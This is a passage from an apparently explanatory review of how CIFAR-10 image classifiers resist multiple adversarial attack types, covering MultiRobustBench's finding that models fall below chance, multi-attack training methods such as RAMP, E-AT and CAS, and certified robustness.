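The top model's minimum ratio of 3.30 means that it does worse than random guessing under at least one attack. A model's accuracy under an attack can't exceed its ratio for that attack, so under that attack the top model labels at most 3.3% of the pictures correctly, or 330 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures. Random guessing gets about 1,000 right, as does answering "airplane" every time. If the specialist scores only 50% on the attack, the model gets at most 165 right. The other 15 models have lower minimum ratios, so each of them also has an attack that takes its accuracy below 3.3%.

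This derivation uses only one fact about the specialists, that none can score above 100%, so poor specialists can't be the reason for the result. It also covers both meanings of "worst case", because union accuracy can't be higher than worst-attack accuracy.

Dai and colleagues did not enter a constant classifier on the leaderboard, but its minimum ratio is easy to work out. It scores 10% under every attack, so its ratio is lowest where the specialist does best, which is on the unaltered test set. If an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 reaches 95% there, the result is

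$$100 \times \frac{10}{95} \approx 10.5$$

That would put the constant classifier first in the worst-case ranking, with about three times the current leader's score. The exact clean accuracy makes little difference, because the ratio would be at least 10 even for a perfect specialist.

The constant classifier would do much worse in the average ranking. If every specialist scored 20%, its average ratio would be 50, still well below the leader's 67.76. Specialists score far more than 20% on the clean test set and against the weakest attacks, which lowers the constant classifier's average. So the average ranking does reward models for recognising pictures. It may also reward them for size, since the three leaders are WRN-28-10 networks, a larger design than the ResNet-18 specialists.

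Dai and colleagues note that the three models with the highest worst-case scores have the lowest clean accuracy of all 16, and suggest that there may be a trade-off between clean accuracy and worst-case performance. A constant classifier would fit the same pattern, with the lowest clean accuracy and the highest worst-case score. This is a reason for caution, because when every model is below chance, a slightly higher minimum ratio might reflect a model that responds a little less to its input. The differences between 2.47, 3.04 and 3.30 are also tiny.

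The leaderboard also reports a stability constant for each model, ranging from 1.75 to 5,823. The lowest value belongs to the manifold-regularised model and is mostly an artefact. Because this model trained on no attacks, the formula compares its clean accuracy only with its accuracy under attacks that barely lower a specialist's accuracy. When Dai and colleagues narrowed the comparison from attacks within three percentage points of difficulty to attacks within one, the constant fell to zero.

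The highest value, 5,823, belongs to the LPIPS-trained model without variation regularisation. A single pair of attacks could produce a number that large if their specialists' accuracies differed by 0.01 percentage points and the model's accuracy differed by 58 points. The MultiRobustBench website advises comparing these constants only between models with the same training attacks. In those comparisons variation regularisation helps, lowering the constant from 2,309.5 with plain PGD training to 1,801 for ℓ∞ training, and from 5,823 to 4,947 for LPIPS training.

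### Which attacks do the damage

Spatial attacks are the hardest for these models. The best ratio that any of the 16 models achieved, averaged over an attack's 20 strengths, was 38.48 on elastic attacks and 50.35 on StAdv. The best model on elastic attacks was trained on ℓ∞ noise with synthetic data, and it ranks only seventh on the overall average. The LPIPS-trained model without variation regularisation did best on StAdv and ranks sixth overall.

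Dai and colleagues report in their conference slides that spatial attacks also generally dominate the worst-case scores. This fits with how the models were trained. Of the 16, 13 were trained only on changes to pixel values under a noise limit, and one had no adversarial training. The other two were trained under an LPIPS limit, which allows some spatial changes, but both still scored below chance on their worst attack.

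The benchmark's spatial and colour attacks were chosen to be hard. Dai and colleagues also tested simple global changes, such as warping the whole picture or shifting its hue, brightness or contrast. They left these out of the rankings because they were much weaker than StAdv and ReColor, which choose a change for each pixel or colour separately. The website shows the results for these simpler attacks. Including them in the rankings would have raised the average accuracies without affecting the worst case.

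### What changes the scores

The 16 models differ in size, training data and length of training, so comparing them doesn't show which of these matters. Dai and colleagues therefore trained more networks themselves, changing one factor at a time. They repeated most experiments with four kinds of training: LPIPS-limited changes at 0.5, ℓ∞ noise at 8/255, ℓ2 noise at 0.5, and a random choice among ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise. To save time, they tested these networks with simpler noise attacks than the leaderboard uses.

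Adding a million synthetic pictures raised the average ratio for every kind of training. With LPIPS training it reached 69.14, which Dai and colleagues say is higher than the average of any model on the leaderboard. But the lead over 67.76 is small, and they warn that scores from the simpler tests are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's, so it may not be a real improvement.

The minimum ratio gained much less from the extra data. It stayed about the same for LPIPS and ℓ∞ training, fell for ℓ2 training, and rose only for training on all three types of noise. For the LPIPS-trained networks, extra data improved the lowest ratio under all three types of noise, the two JPEG attacks, and LPIPS-limited changes. Their average rose because they improved against most attack types, but their minimum did not because it was set by elastic attacks, against which the extra data did not help.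 The extra data also made these networks clearly worse against StAdv and ReColor.

Larger networks usually do better against the noise they trained on, as earlier research had found. But on the benchmark's attacks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally had higher ratios than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. With ℓ∞ training, ResNet-101 had much higher clean accuracy than the small networks but a lower ratio. Dai and colleagues suggest that larger networks overfit to the attacks they train on, and so generalise less well to others. Among LPIPS-trained networks, however, the larger ones tended to have the higher minimum ratio under StAdv and ReColor. The networks at the top of the average ranking are also fairly large.

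Dai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data, and saved a copy every five epochs. The average ratio generally rose throughout training, but the minimum ratio fell. With ℓ∞ and ℓ2 training, most of the drop came in the first 50 epochs, after which the minimum stayed near zero.

Measured by accuracy on the worst attack, the networks were most robust before training. The paper's explanation is that an untrained network guesses, so it can still score about 10% on that attack. This can only be true if the attacks barely change the untrained network's answers, since they could otherwise push its score below 10% too. As the network learns to use the picture, its answers become easier to change by altering the picture.

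With LPIPS training, elastic attacks caused the fall. For the other attack types, the lowest ratio mostly rose during training, although the ratio for LPIPS-limited changes began to decline after about 100 epochs. Dai and colleagues attributed this decline to overfitting.

**Training on elastic attacks.** Adding elastic attacks to LPIPS training hardly changed the curves over the course of training, though it should have helped if these attacks do so much damage because the models had not been trained on them. For each picture, Dai and colleagues generated an LPIPS-limited change and an elastic attack at strength 0.7, then trained on whichever gave the higher loss.

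Kang and colleagues had found a similar problem when they trained networks on ℓ∞ noise and elastic attacks together. Three such networks had UAR scores of 63, 65 and 43 on elastic attacks, while networks trained on elastic attacks alone scored 68, 81 and 91. Both results suggest that the poor worst-case scores aren't due only to a lack of training on the attacks. The evidence is limited, though, because each result comes from one way of combining two attacks, and Dai and colleagues tried only a single elastic strength.

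### Are the strongest attacks too strong?

The worst-case scores depend on the maximum strength of each attack type. Five of the types have a usual maximum, and the benchmark goes well beyond it for each of them. The ℓ1 figure of 12 in this table is the default in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025).

| Attack type | Customary ε | Top ε in the benchmark | Top ÷ customary | Strengths above customary |
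|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 noise | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 16 of 20 |
| ℓ∞ noise | 8/255 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 14 of 20 |
| ℓ1 noise | 12 | 30 | 2.5 | 12 of 20 |
| StAdv | 0.05 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 10 of 20 |
| ReColor | 0.06 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 8 of 20 |

Of the 100 attacks of these types, 60 are stronger than those researchers normally test, which also affects the average ratio.

A strong attack is a fair test as long as the picture still shows the same thing. Dai and colleagues intended the benchmark to cover attacks that do not visually change a picture's class. They print sample pictures for every attack type and strength, but report no experiment in which people labelled the attacked pictures.

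Judging by the size of the changes allowed, most labels should still be correct after noise is added. At the top ℓ1 strength of 30, an attacker can move 30 colour values across their full range, enough to turn ten of a picture's 1,024 pixels from black to white. The top ℓ2 strength allows the same change to only two pixels, or a shift of about 11 steps out of 255 in every colour value. At the top ℓ∞ strength, every colour value can move by about 25 steps, which is easy to see but is a fifth of the change needed to turn any picture solid grey.

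The elastic and JPEG attacks are more doubtful, because CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that moving pixels around or changing the JPEG encoding can destroy much of the detail. A 32 × 32 picture contains only 16 of the 8 × 8 blocks that JPEG works with. For this reason, *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) treats full-resolution pictures as necessary for elastic and JPEG attacks and uses them in its experiments. But Kang and colleagues later used both attacks on CIFAR-10, at strengths they calibrated for it.

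The strongest attacks may make some test pictures unrecognisable, but this could explain the result only if it happened to a great many of them. The best model gets at most 3.3% of all pictures right under its worst attack. For that to be 10% of the recognisable pictures, the rate expected from random guessing, at least two thirds of the test set would have to be unrecognisable.

The specialists' accuracy at the same strength would be a useful check. If a specialist still labels 40% of the pictures correctly under the strongest elastic attack, those pictures must still contain enough information to identify them, and a model that scores 3% has failed to learn something it could have learned. If the specialist scores close to 10%, the attack may be too strong for any classifier of that kind. The model would still do worse than guessing, but so might every other model that uses the picture.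 Dai and colleagues do not list the specialists' accuracies in their paper, but the website can plot them against those of any model on the leaderboard.

Some evidence suggests that spatial attacks can push a model below chance without extreme strengths. The ℓ2-trained model that Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tested scored 2.08% under StAdv at 0.05, half the benchmark's top strength. But this is only one model, and the benchmark paper doesn't give a worst-case ranking for customary strengths alone. The finding that all 16 models fall below chance is based on the full range of strengths.

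### What the tests leave out

For noise, the benchmark's reduced version of AutoAttack can't explain why the models fell below chance, since the missing searches could only have broken more pictures. Running the attacks for more rounds could also only have broken more pictures. StAdv and ReColor ran for 20 rounds, the same number as in the specialists' training, whereas *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* ran the JPEG attack for ten rounds in training and 50 in testing, to make sure that the search had converged.

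The ratios are less reliable than the claim about guessing. A specialist may benefit more than other models from a weak search, because it trained against nearly the same search used to test it. Dai and colleagues also chose each specialist's best epoch by its robust accuracy on the test set, which makes the specialists look slightly better than they are. Both effects would make the other models' ratios too low.

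The choice of models is a more serious limit on the headline result. Dai and colleagues write in their abstract that "all existing models perform worse than random guessing", but they tested 16. They included only deterministic models with usable gradients, which excluded randomised smoothing and diffusion purification, so the benchmark provides no evidence about those defences.

All the results also come from CIFAR-10. Dai and colleagues say that the evaluation takes too much computing time for large networks or large datasets such as ImageNet. They hoped to add other datasets later, but the MultiRobustBench website still describes two leaderboards, both for CIFAR-10. Larger pictures would change what a spatial attack can do before a person notices it.

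### Later models

The 16 models date from 2022 or earlier, and defences against single attacks have improved since then. RobustBench ranks defences by their accuracy under a single type of noise. Adversarial training with synthetic pictures, one of the strongest methods among the 16 models, was at the top when Dai and colleagues wrote their paper. A larger version of the model they tested, with 66.56% accuracy under ℓ∞ noise at 8/255, has since dropped to 11th place. The four models just above it score between 67.3% and 68.9%. Gains of one or two points against noise give little reason to expect a model to withstand strong elastic attacks, but only a test could show whether it does.

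The leaderboard has gained at least one entry, a model called E-AT that was fine-tuned on several types of noise. Its average ratio is 52.17, well below the leaders'. Wang and colleagues compared E-AT and three older entries with their own method, CAS, which fine-tunes a network on 21 attack types, picking one at each step. Unlike the original 16 models, CAS trains on elastic and JPEG attacks.

| Network | Leaderboard entry | Its average ratio | CAS average ratio |
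|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Manifold regularisation | 58.74 | 61.87 |
| PreAct-ResNet-18 | E-AT | 52.17 | 51.89 |
| WRN-28-10 | Three types of noise, no extra data | 63.54 | 61.05 |
| ResNet-50 | LPIPS | 58.49 | 57.17 |

CAS came out ahead on only one of the four networks, though it sometimes needed far less computation, about a twelfth as much as the older method on WRN-28-10. The wider training may have helped less than expected because Wang and colleagues set the strengths of their non-noise attacks so that the starting model kept roughly 20% to 60% accuracy, while the benchmark includes much stronger settings. They report only average ratios, so it is unclear whether training on elastic attacks lifted CAS above chance in the worst case.

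## How well do models resist several attacks they were trained on?

The 16 models on MultiRobustBench mostly faced attacks they hadn't trained on, often at several times the usual strength. Models do much better against a few attacks they have trained on, at moderate strength. The most common such test on CIFAR-10 combines ℓ∞ noise at 8/255, ℓ2 noise at 0.5 and ℓ1 noise at 12. Small networks trained on all three types have a union accuracy of 40% to 45%, and a very large one has reached 53.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. Training on several attacks lowers clean accuracy and can take up to three times as long. It also gives slightly lower accuracy on the hardest attack than training on that attack alone.

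### Two attacks at once

A defender who has a specialist for each attack might simply combine them. But as Tramèr and Boneh point out, a combination of two classifiers that each resist one attack may resist neither. If the classifiers add up their scores, for example, an attacker only has to make one of them so confident in a wrong answer that it outweighs the other. Tramèr and Boneh therefore trained single networks on several attacks, using two methods that they called "avg" and "max":

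$$\text{avg:}\quad \min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{a \in A}\;\max_{x' \in C_a(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

$$\text{max:}\quad \min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{a \in A}\;\max_{x' \in C_a(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\right]$$

Here C_a(x) is the perturbation set of attack a, and m is the number of attacks. In both methods, the defender runs every attack on each training image. Avg then trains for average accuracy by changing the weights to reduce the mean loss over all the altered versions. Max trains for union accuracy by using only the version with the highest loss, which can come from a different attack for each image.

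Tramèr and Boneh needed a better attack before they could train models on ℓ1 noise. Under an ℓ1 limit, the step that raises the loss fastest changes a single colour value, so ordinary projected gradient descent takes very many rounds to produce a useful perturbation. They designed SLIDE, which changes all the values with the largest gradients at once.

On CIFAR-10 they used ℓ∞ noise at 4/255, half the strength that is now usual. They paired it with either ℓ1 noise at about 7.8 or rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels. These are the union accuracies on 1,000 test images:

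| Trained on | ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise | ℓ∞ noise and rotations |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ noise only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other attack only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both, avg | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Both, max | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Limit if nothing were lost | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The last row gives the lower of the two specialists' accuracies. A single model would reach this limit if it matched each specialist on that specialist's attack and its errors under the two attacks overlapped as much as possible. The max networks fell about five points short in both experiments, a small loss compared with the gain from training on both attacks. Neither specialist beat guessing against ℓ∞ noise and rotations together, while the network trained on both scored more than six times the chance level.

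The avg and max networks classified all their attacked training images correctly, so the shortfall appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspected that the networks had memorised the training images because they had not found features that resist both attacks. In the rotation experiment, at least part of the shortfall was avoidable. Rotating or shifting an image leaves black pixels at its edges, which a classifier could use to choose the right specialist for each image. This would give the best possible average accuracy on the two attacks, but the avg network didn't learn to do it.

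The results on MNIST's handwritten digits were more mixed. With ℓ∞ noise and rotations, max reached a union accuracy of 83.8%, against a limit of 91.4%. With ℓ∞ noise at 0.3, ℓ2 noise at 2 and ℓ1 noise at 10, the networks reached only about 50%, which is still five times the chance level, although a separate specialist did well on each type. The gradient masking mentioned earlier was part of the cause. The networks ignored pixel values below a threshold, which stops ℓ∞ noise because most pixels in a digit are black and the attacker can't raise them far enough. It also leaves ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks without a gradient to follow, even though they could push a few pixels over the threshold.

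### Methods that need fewer attacks

The computation needed for avg and max grows in proportion to the number of attacks, since the defender runs every attack on every image. Several later methods reduce this computation. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) compares these methods with its own.

*Multiple steepest descent* (MSD), which Maini, Wong and Kolter proposed in 2020, merges the attacks into one search. In each round, it tries one step for each type of noise from the same point and continues from the result with the highest loss. The search can therefore switch from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 noise partway through, whereas max compares the attacks only after they have finished.

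*Stochastic adversarial training* (SAT) picks one attack at random at each training step. If every attack is equally likely, the weights change in the same direction on average as under avg. Each step is noisier, but with three attacks it takes about a third of the computation.

*Extreme norm adversarial training* (E-AT), introduced by Croce and Hein in 2022, also runs one attack at a time, but it chooses only between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ noise. Leaving out ℓ2 noise does little harm at the usual strengths, for a geometric reason. Any ℓ2 change of length up to

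$$\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\,\varepsilon_\infty} = \sqrt{12 \times \tfrac{8}{255}} \approx 0.61$$

is a weighted average of an allowed ℓ1 change and an allowed ℓ∞ change. If a classifier is close to linear around an image and gets every ℓ1 and ℓ∞ change right, it will also get these weighted averages right. The usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5 is below 0.61, so it adds nothing new for such a classifier.

E-AT is also a quick fine-tuning method. The defender takes a network that already resists one type of noise and trains it for a few more epochs. The network can lose its original robustness in the process. When Jiang and Singh fine-tuned an ℓ∞-trained network on ℓ1 noise, it lost much of its resistance to ℓ∞ noise within one epoch.

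RAMP, the method of Jiang and Singh, tries to prevent this loss. It first identifies the two attacks with the largest perturbation sets by volume, which are ℓ1 and ℓ∞ noise at the usual strengths. At each step, the defender runs both attacks and computes

$$L_{\text{RAMP}} = L_{\max} + \lambda\, L_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term is the larger of the losses under the two attacks. The second term applies only to images that the network still classifies correctly under one chosen attack, such as ℓ∞ noise. It penalises the network for giving different class probabilities when the other attack alters the same image. The penalty's weight is λ.

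RAMP also uses ordinary training to recover some accuracy on clean images. In each epoch, the defender trains one copy of the network on clean images and another on attacked ones, then compares how the weights changed in each layer. If the two changes point in broadly similar directions, the defender adds part of the clean change to the attacked one. Otherwise, the defender discards the clean change.

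The next table compares these methods on a small network, PreAct ResNet-18, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The attacks are ℓ∞ noise at 8/255, ℓ2 noise at 0.5 and ℓ1 noise at 12, all run with AutoAttack. Each figure is the mean of five training runs.

| Method | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avg | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| SAT | 83.9% | 40.7% | 68.0% | 54.0% | 40.4% |
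| E-AT | 82.2% | 42.7% | 67.5% | 53.6% | 42.4% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9% |
| Max | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| RAMP (λ = 5) | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% |

All six methods score at least four times the chance level, and they differ by less than five points. Every network is least accurate against ℓ∞ noise. Max, MSD and RAMP concentrate on it, so they do better against ℓ∞ noise and worse against ℓ1 noise and on clean images. SAT and avg score nearly the same, as expected from their shared average direction. RAMP's lead over max is within the variation between runs, which was 0.6 to 0.7 points for the two methods.

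Jiang and Singh also trained a network of about the same size on ℓ∞ noise alone. It had 84.2% accuracy on clean images and 47.4% under ℓ∞ noise. Training on all three types of noise therefore lowered the max network's accuracy by about four points on clean images and two points under ℓ∞ noise.

For these networks, the worst-case error is nearly the same whether "worst case" means the worst attack overall or the worst attack for each image. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) divides the union error into the error under the most damaging attack and the share of images that survive that attack but fail under another. For the max network, these are 54.3% and 1.7%, so nearly every image that survives ℓ∞ noise also survives the other two types.

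**Training time.** On one A100 graphics processor, an epoch for this network took 78 seconds with E-AT, 157 with RAMP and 219 with max, or about 1.7, 3.5 and 4.9 hours over the 80 epochs of training from scratch. E-AT's union accuracy is less than two points below max's, and it trains in about a third of the time. The ratio was similar for the other networks Jiang and Singh timed.

Fine-tuning makes multi-attack training practical for networks that would take a lot of compute to train from scratch. Jiang and Singh started from a WRN-70-16, a very large network that others had already trained on ℓ∞ noise with extra data. After fine-tuning with RAMP, it had 90.6% clean accuracy and the 53.3% union accuracy mentioned above. E-AT reached 51.6% union accuracy from the same starting point.

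They also fine-tuned XCiT-S, an image transformer, on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The attacks were ℓ∞ noise at 4/255, ℓ2 noise at 2 and ℓ1 noise at 255. Union accuracy was 29.1% with RAMP and 23.4% with E-AT, compared with 0.1% for guessing. One epoch of fine-tuning was enough, which takes about 23 hours with RAMP and 11 with E-AT.

### How much the limits matter

The attack strengths affect union accuracy far more than the training method does. Jiang and Singh retrained the small CIFAR-10 network for several sets of limits on attack strength, using each set for both training and testing. In this table, RAMP uses its default setting, λ = 2.

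| ℓ∞ limit | ℓ2 limit | ℓ1 limit | E-AT union | RAMP union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 55.4% | 59.1% |
| 4/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 53.7% | 57.4% |
| 8/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 42.4% | 44.0% |
| 12/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 28.7% | 33.3% |
| 16/255 | 0.5 | 12 | 18.7% | 25.0% |
| 8/255 | 1.5 | 12 | 25.5% | 37.1% |

Raising the ℓ∞ limit from 2/255 to 16/255 cuts RAMP's union accuracy by more than half, even though the network is trained against the stronger attack. Accuracy at 16/255 is still two and a half times the 10% expected from chance. The benchmark of Dai and colleagues raises the ℓ∞ limit to about 25/255 and strengthens the other attack types too. These results don't show whether a network trained against all of those stronger attacks would stay above chance.

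E-AT's shortcut works less well in the last row, where the ℓ2 limit of 1.5 is far above 0.61. Many ℓ2 changes are then no longer weighted averages of the changes used in training, so E-AT's accuracy under ℓ2 noise drops to 25.5%, which is also its union accuracy. Max, which also trains on ℓ2 noise, has a union accuracy of 35.6% at these limits.

The limits also explain why the 2019 figure of 61.1% looks better than most of the newer ones. Tramèr and Boneh used weaker ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise and left out ℓ2 noise in that experiment. If a paper reports union accuracy without the limits, readers can't tell whether a high score comes from a good defence or weak attacks.

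Recent improvements are small by comparison. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on a network's error under attack that depends partly on how strongly its weights are correlated. It then adds a penalty to adversarial training that reduces these correlations. The penalty is estimated from the last layer's outputs, because computing it for every layer would take too long.

Adding S2O to RAMP raised union accuracy from 59.1% to 59.9% at the limits in the first row of the table, and from 37.1% to 37.5% at the limits in the last row. Jin and colleagues don't report how much these figures vary between runs. RAMP's own results varied by 0.2 to 0.6 points between runs at the usual limits, so the gain may be partly due to chance. In Jin and colleagues' tests with a single attack, S2O made each epoch about 20% longer.

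### Choosing a specialist for each image

All these methods train one set of weights to resist every attack. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) returns to combining specialists, using a *mixture of experts*. In such a network, some layers have several versions, called experts, and a small component called a router picks one version for each image.

They don't train every expert separately. They first train one network on ℓ1 noise and one on ℓ∞ noise, with weights θ₁ and θ₂, and then connect the two by a curve:

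$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\omega + t^2\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

Each value of t gives the weights of a complete network. The two ends stay fixed, while training adjusts the bend ω so that networks all along the curve resist the three types of noise. Networks near an end resist that end's type best, and some in between resist ℓ2 noise better. Zhang and Wang pick four networks from the curve, one for clean images and one for each type of noise. They copy only the three layers that matter most for robustness from each network, and the experts share the other layers. They then train the experts and routers together.

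| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 noise | 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 4/255, 2, 75 |
| Chance level | 1% | 1% |
| Union accuracy with MSD | 15.21% | 35.84% |
| Union accuracy with one network from a curve | 15.86% | 37.52% |
| Union accuracy with Robust CurveMoE | 18.23% | 39.65% |
| Clean accuracy with Robust CurveMoE | 58.34% | 73.58% |

Robust CurveMoE scores 18 times the chance level on CIFAR-100 and about 40 times on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. But chance is only 1% with 100 classes, and on CIFAR-100 the attacks still make the network misclassify more than two thirds of the images it classifies correctly when they are unaltered. Using experts in five layers instead of three raised union accuracy to 19.45% on CIFAR-100 and 42.93% on ImageNet-100. Going to seven layers brought no further gain, and on CIFAR-100 it increased training time from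 about 15 hours to 35.

An attacker can also target the router, using ℓ∞ noise to try to steer an image to the ℓ1 expert and make that expert answer wrongly. When Zhang and Wang tested this attack, accuracy fell to 14.58% on CIFAR-100 and 38.18% on ImageNet-100. Both are below the union accuracies in the table, which were measured with AutoAttack and are therefore probably a little too high.

The same test shows why the experts can't be too specialised. Zhang and Wang chose them only from networks whose accuracy on their worst type of noise was within two points of the best on the curve. When they relaxed this limit to ten points, the ImageNet-100 model's accuracy rose from 41.96% to 47.53% under ordinary ℓ∞ attacks but fell from 38.18% to 15.67% under the attack on the router.

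### Training on 21 attacks

Most of this research covers only noise. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues added StAdv and ReColor to two types of noise and reached about 37% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against all four. The CAS method of Wang and colleagues trains on 21 types of attack, including blur, fog, snow, wood-grain patterns and JPEG noise.

They first measured which attacks conflict. Starting from an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network, they fine-tuned it on 11 attacks in turn, for three epochs each, and recorded how each round changed its accuracy under all 11. Training on ℓ1 noise or striped patterns helped against many other attacks, while training on JPEG noise or wood-grain patterns did the most harm. The effects also depended on direction, as training on ℓ∞ noise improved resistance to ℓ2 noise, but training on ℓ2 noise reduced resistance to ℓ∞ noise. Across all pairs of attacks, the total losses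 outweighed the total gains.

Wang and colleagues explain this with an estimate of how far the weights can safely move. Suppose a round of training on a new attack shifts the weights by Δθ. To a second-order approximation, the average loss over the old and new attacks still falls if

$$\lVert \Delta\theta \rVert < \frac{2\,\lVert \nabla R_{\text{avg}} \rVert \cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

Here R_avg is the average loss, ψ is the angle between its gradient and the gradient for the new attack, and λ_max measures how sharply the average loss curves. If the two gradients are nearly perpendicular, cos ψ is small and only a tiny shift is safe. Training on one attack for several epochs can easily exceed that limit, so it is better to switch attacks often.

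Some of the measured conflict may only reflect unstable training, though. Training on an attack that coarsens the image's pixels even lowered the network's accuracy under that attack. Wang and colleagues suggest that three epochs may have been too few for training to settle. Each result could also depend on the order of the attacks, since every round started from the previous round's final weights.

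CAS treats the choice of attack as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who must decide which of several slot machines to play. The gambler has to balance playing the machine that has paid best so far against trying the others to learn more about them. In CAS, each attack is a machine, and its payoff R_v has two parts. The first is how quickly the loss under attack v has been falling. The second is an estimate of how training on v has affected the losses under the other attacks. CAS turns the payoff into a score:

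$$\text{score}_v = e^{\alpha R_v} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{N_v}}$$

N is the total number of training steps so far, N_v is the number that used attack v, and α sets how much the payoff counts. The second term is large for attacks that CAS has rarely used. At each step, CAS draws one attack at random, with probability proportional to the attack's score multiplied by a weight that the defender chooses.

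Ten epochs of fine-tuning with CAS on CIFAR-10 raised average accuracy over the 21 attacks from 33.5% to 51.8%. The three types of noise count for half of this average. SAT, which picks attacks at random, reached 51.4%, and avg, which runs all 21 attacks at every step, reached 51.5%. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Averaged over three datasets, CAS took about 40 minutes and avg about 13 hours. SAT was as fast as CAS, so most of the time saved comes from running one attack per step, and the bandit calculation adds little on CIFAR-10.

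When Wang and colleagues added the attacks to training group by group, average accuracy over all attacks rose steadily, but accuracy against noise, which the training already covered, fell slightly but consistently.

The 51.8% average is well above the 10% that a constant classifier would score. But Wang and colleagues report neither union accuracy nor worst-attack accuracy, so the network's accuracy might still be below chance on one or two attacks. The attacks other than noise were also mild enough that few would have reduced even the starting network's accuracy below chance.

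### Guaranteed accuracy against several types

Except for the exhaustive search over rotations, the union accuracies so far depend on attacks that might have missed some adversarial examples. A certificate rules this out for a given image and set of limits. Research on certificates for several types of noise goes back at least to *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019), which introduced the training method MMR-Universal. This method provides guarantees for every ℓp noise limit with p ≥ 1, including ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

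CURE, the newer method of Jiang and colleagues, covers ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise together. It builds on *interval bound propagation*, which starts with the range each colour value could take under attack, then calculates the range of possible outputs for each layer, up to the final class scores. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no allowed change can alter the answer, and the image is certified. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones, because the calculation ignores how values depend on each other. The method can therefore fail to certify a robust image, but it never certifies one that an allowed change could cause the model to misclassify.

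Training directly on such wide ranges greatly reduces accuracy. CURE instead searches for an adversarial example, as in adversarial training, and computes the ranges only for a small box around it. This makes the training loss an approximation, so the finished network has to be verified separately to get the guarantee.

CURE combines ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise by taking a weighted sum of the two losses, using the higher loss, or randomly splitting each batch between the two types of noise. These three methods closely match avg, max and SAT, respectively. Another version adds a penalty, like RAMP's, that keeps the guaranteed margins under the two types of noise similar for images already certified for one.

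Networks trained for certified robustness to one type of noise transfer badly to another. On CIFAR-10, with limits of 8/255 for ℓ∞ noise and 0.5 for ℓ2 noise, the network trained for ℓ∞ noise was certified against ℓ2 noise on only 6.0% of test images, and the network trained for ℓ2 noise was certified against ℓ∞ noise on none. Both therefore had a certified union accuracy (the share of images certified against both types of noise) below chance, although their true union accuracy could have been higher.

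For CURE, Jiang and colleagues report a certified union accuracy of 25.8% on CIFAR-10, 32.0% on MNIST's digits and 10.6% on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. In their list of contributions, they describe the same numbers as improvements over an earlier method. If so, the accuracies are at least that high. The results cover several sets of limits, so they don't all apply at the strengths in the earlier tables. Random guessing would score 10%, 10% and 0.5%, and no future attack within the certified limits can push these networks below those levels on the same test images.

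## How well do models resist attacks they were not trained on?

A model trained on one type of attack usually does worse than guessing when an attacker can choose among many other types, even at moderate strengths. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks against 12 attack types. Union accuracy was 0.10% for a network trained only on ℓ2 noise and 1.31% for one trained only on ℓ∞ noise. Adding a training penalty that limits how far small changes to an image move the network's outputs raised union accuracy to 8.36% at best, still below the 10% expected from guessing. That best network did beat guessing against each attack separately, with 26.57% accuracy under the worst one.

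The penalty can raise a network above chance on both measures when it faces only four attack types. A network trained on ℓ2 noise with the penalty had a union accuracy of 31.27% over ℓ2 noise, ℓ∞ noise, StAdv and ReColor.

### One attack in training, twelve in testing

Four of the 12 attacks are ℓ2 noise, ℓ∞ noise, StAdv and ReColor at their usual strengths. The other eight come from ImageNet-UA, a later version of the test by Kang and colleagues, whose 2019 paper introduced the term "unforeseen attack". These eight are Elastic, JPEG, Glitch, Kaleidoscope, Pixel, which coarsens the picture, and three attacks that add snow, wood grain or striped patterns known as Gabor noise. All eight ran at the strength that ImageNet-UA labels medium.

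Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues trained a separate network on each of the 12 attacks, without any penalty. The table gives results for eight of them.

| Trained on | Clean | Own attack | Average of 12 | Worst attack | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ noise | 85.53% | 50.98% | 48.66% | 6.34% | 1.31% |
| ℓ2 noise | 91.08% | 70.02% | 44.25% | 0.79% | 0.10% |
| JPEG | 90.26% | 73.46% | 42.30% | 0.52% | 0.09% |
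| ReColor | 93.61% | 67.48% | 38.66% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| StAdv | 87.12% | 56.22% | 34.24% | 0.07% | 0.05% |
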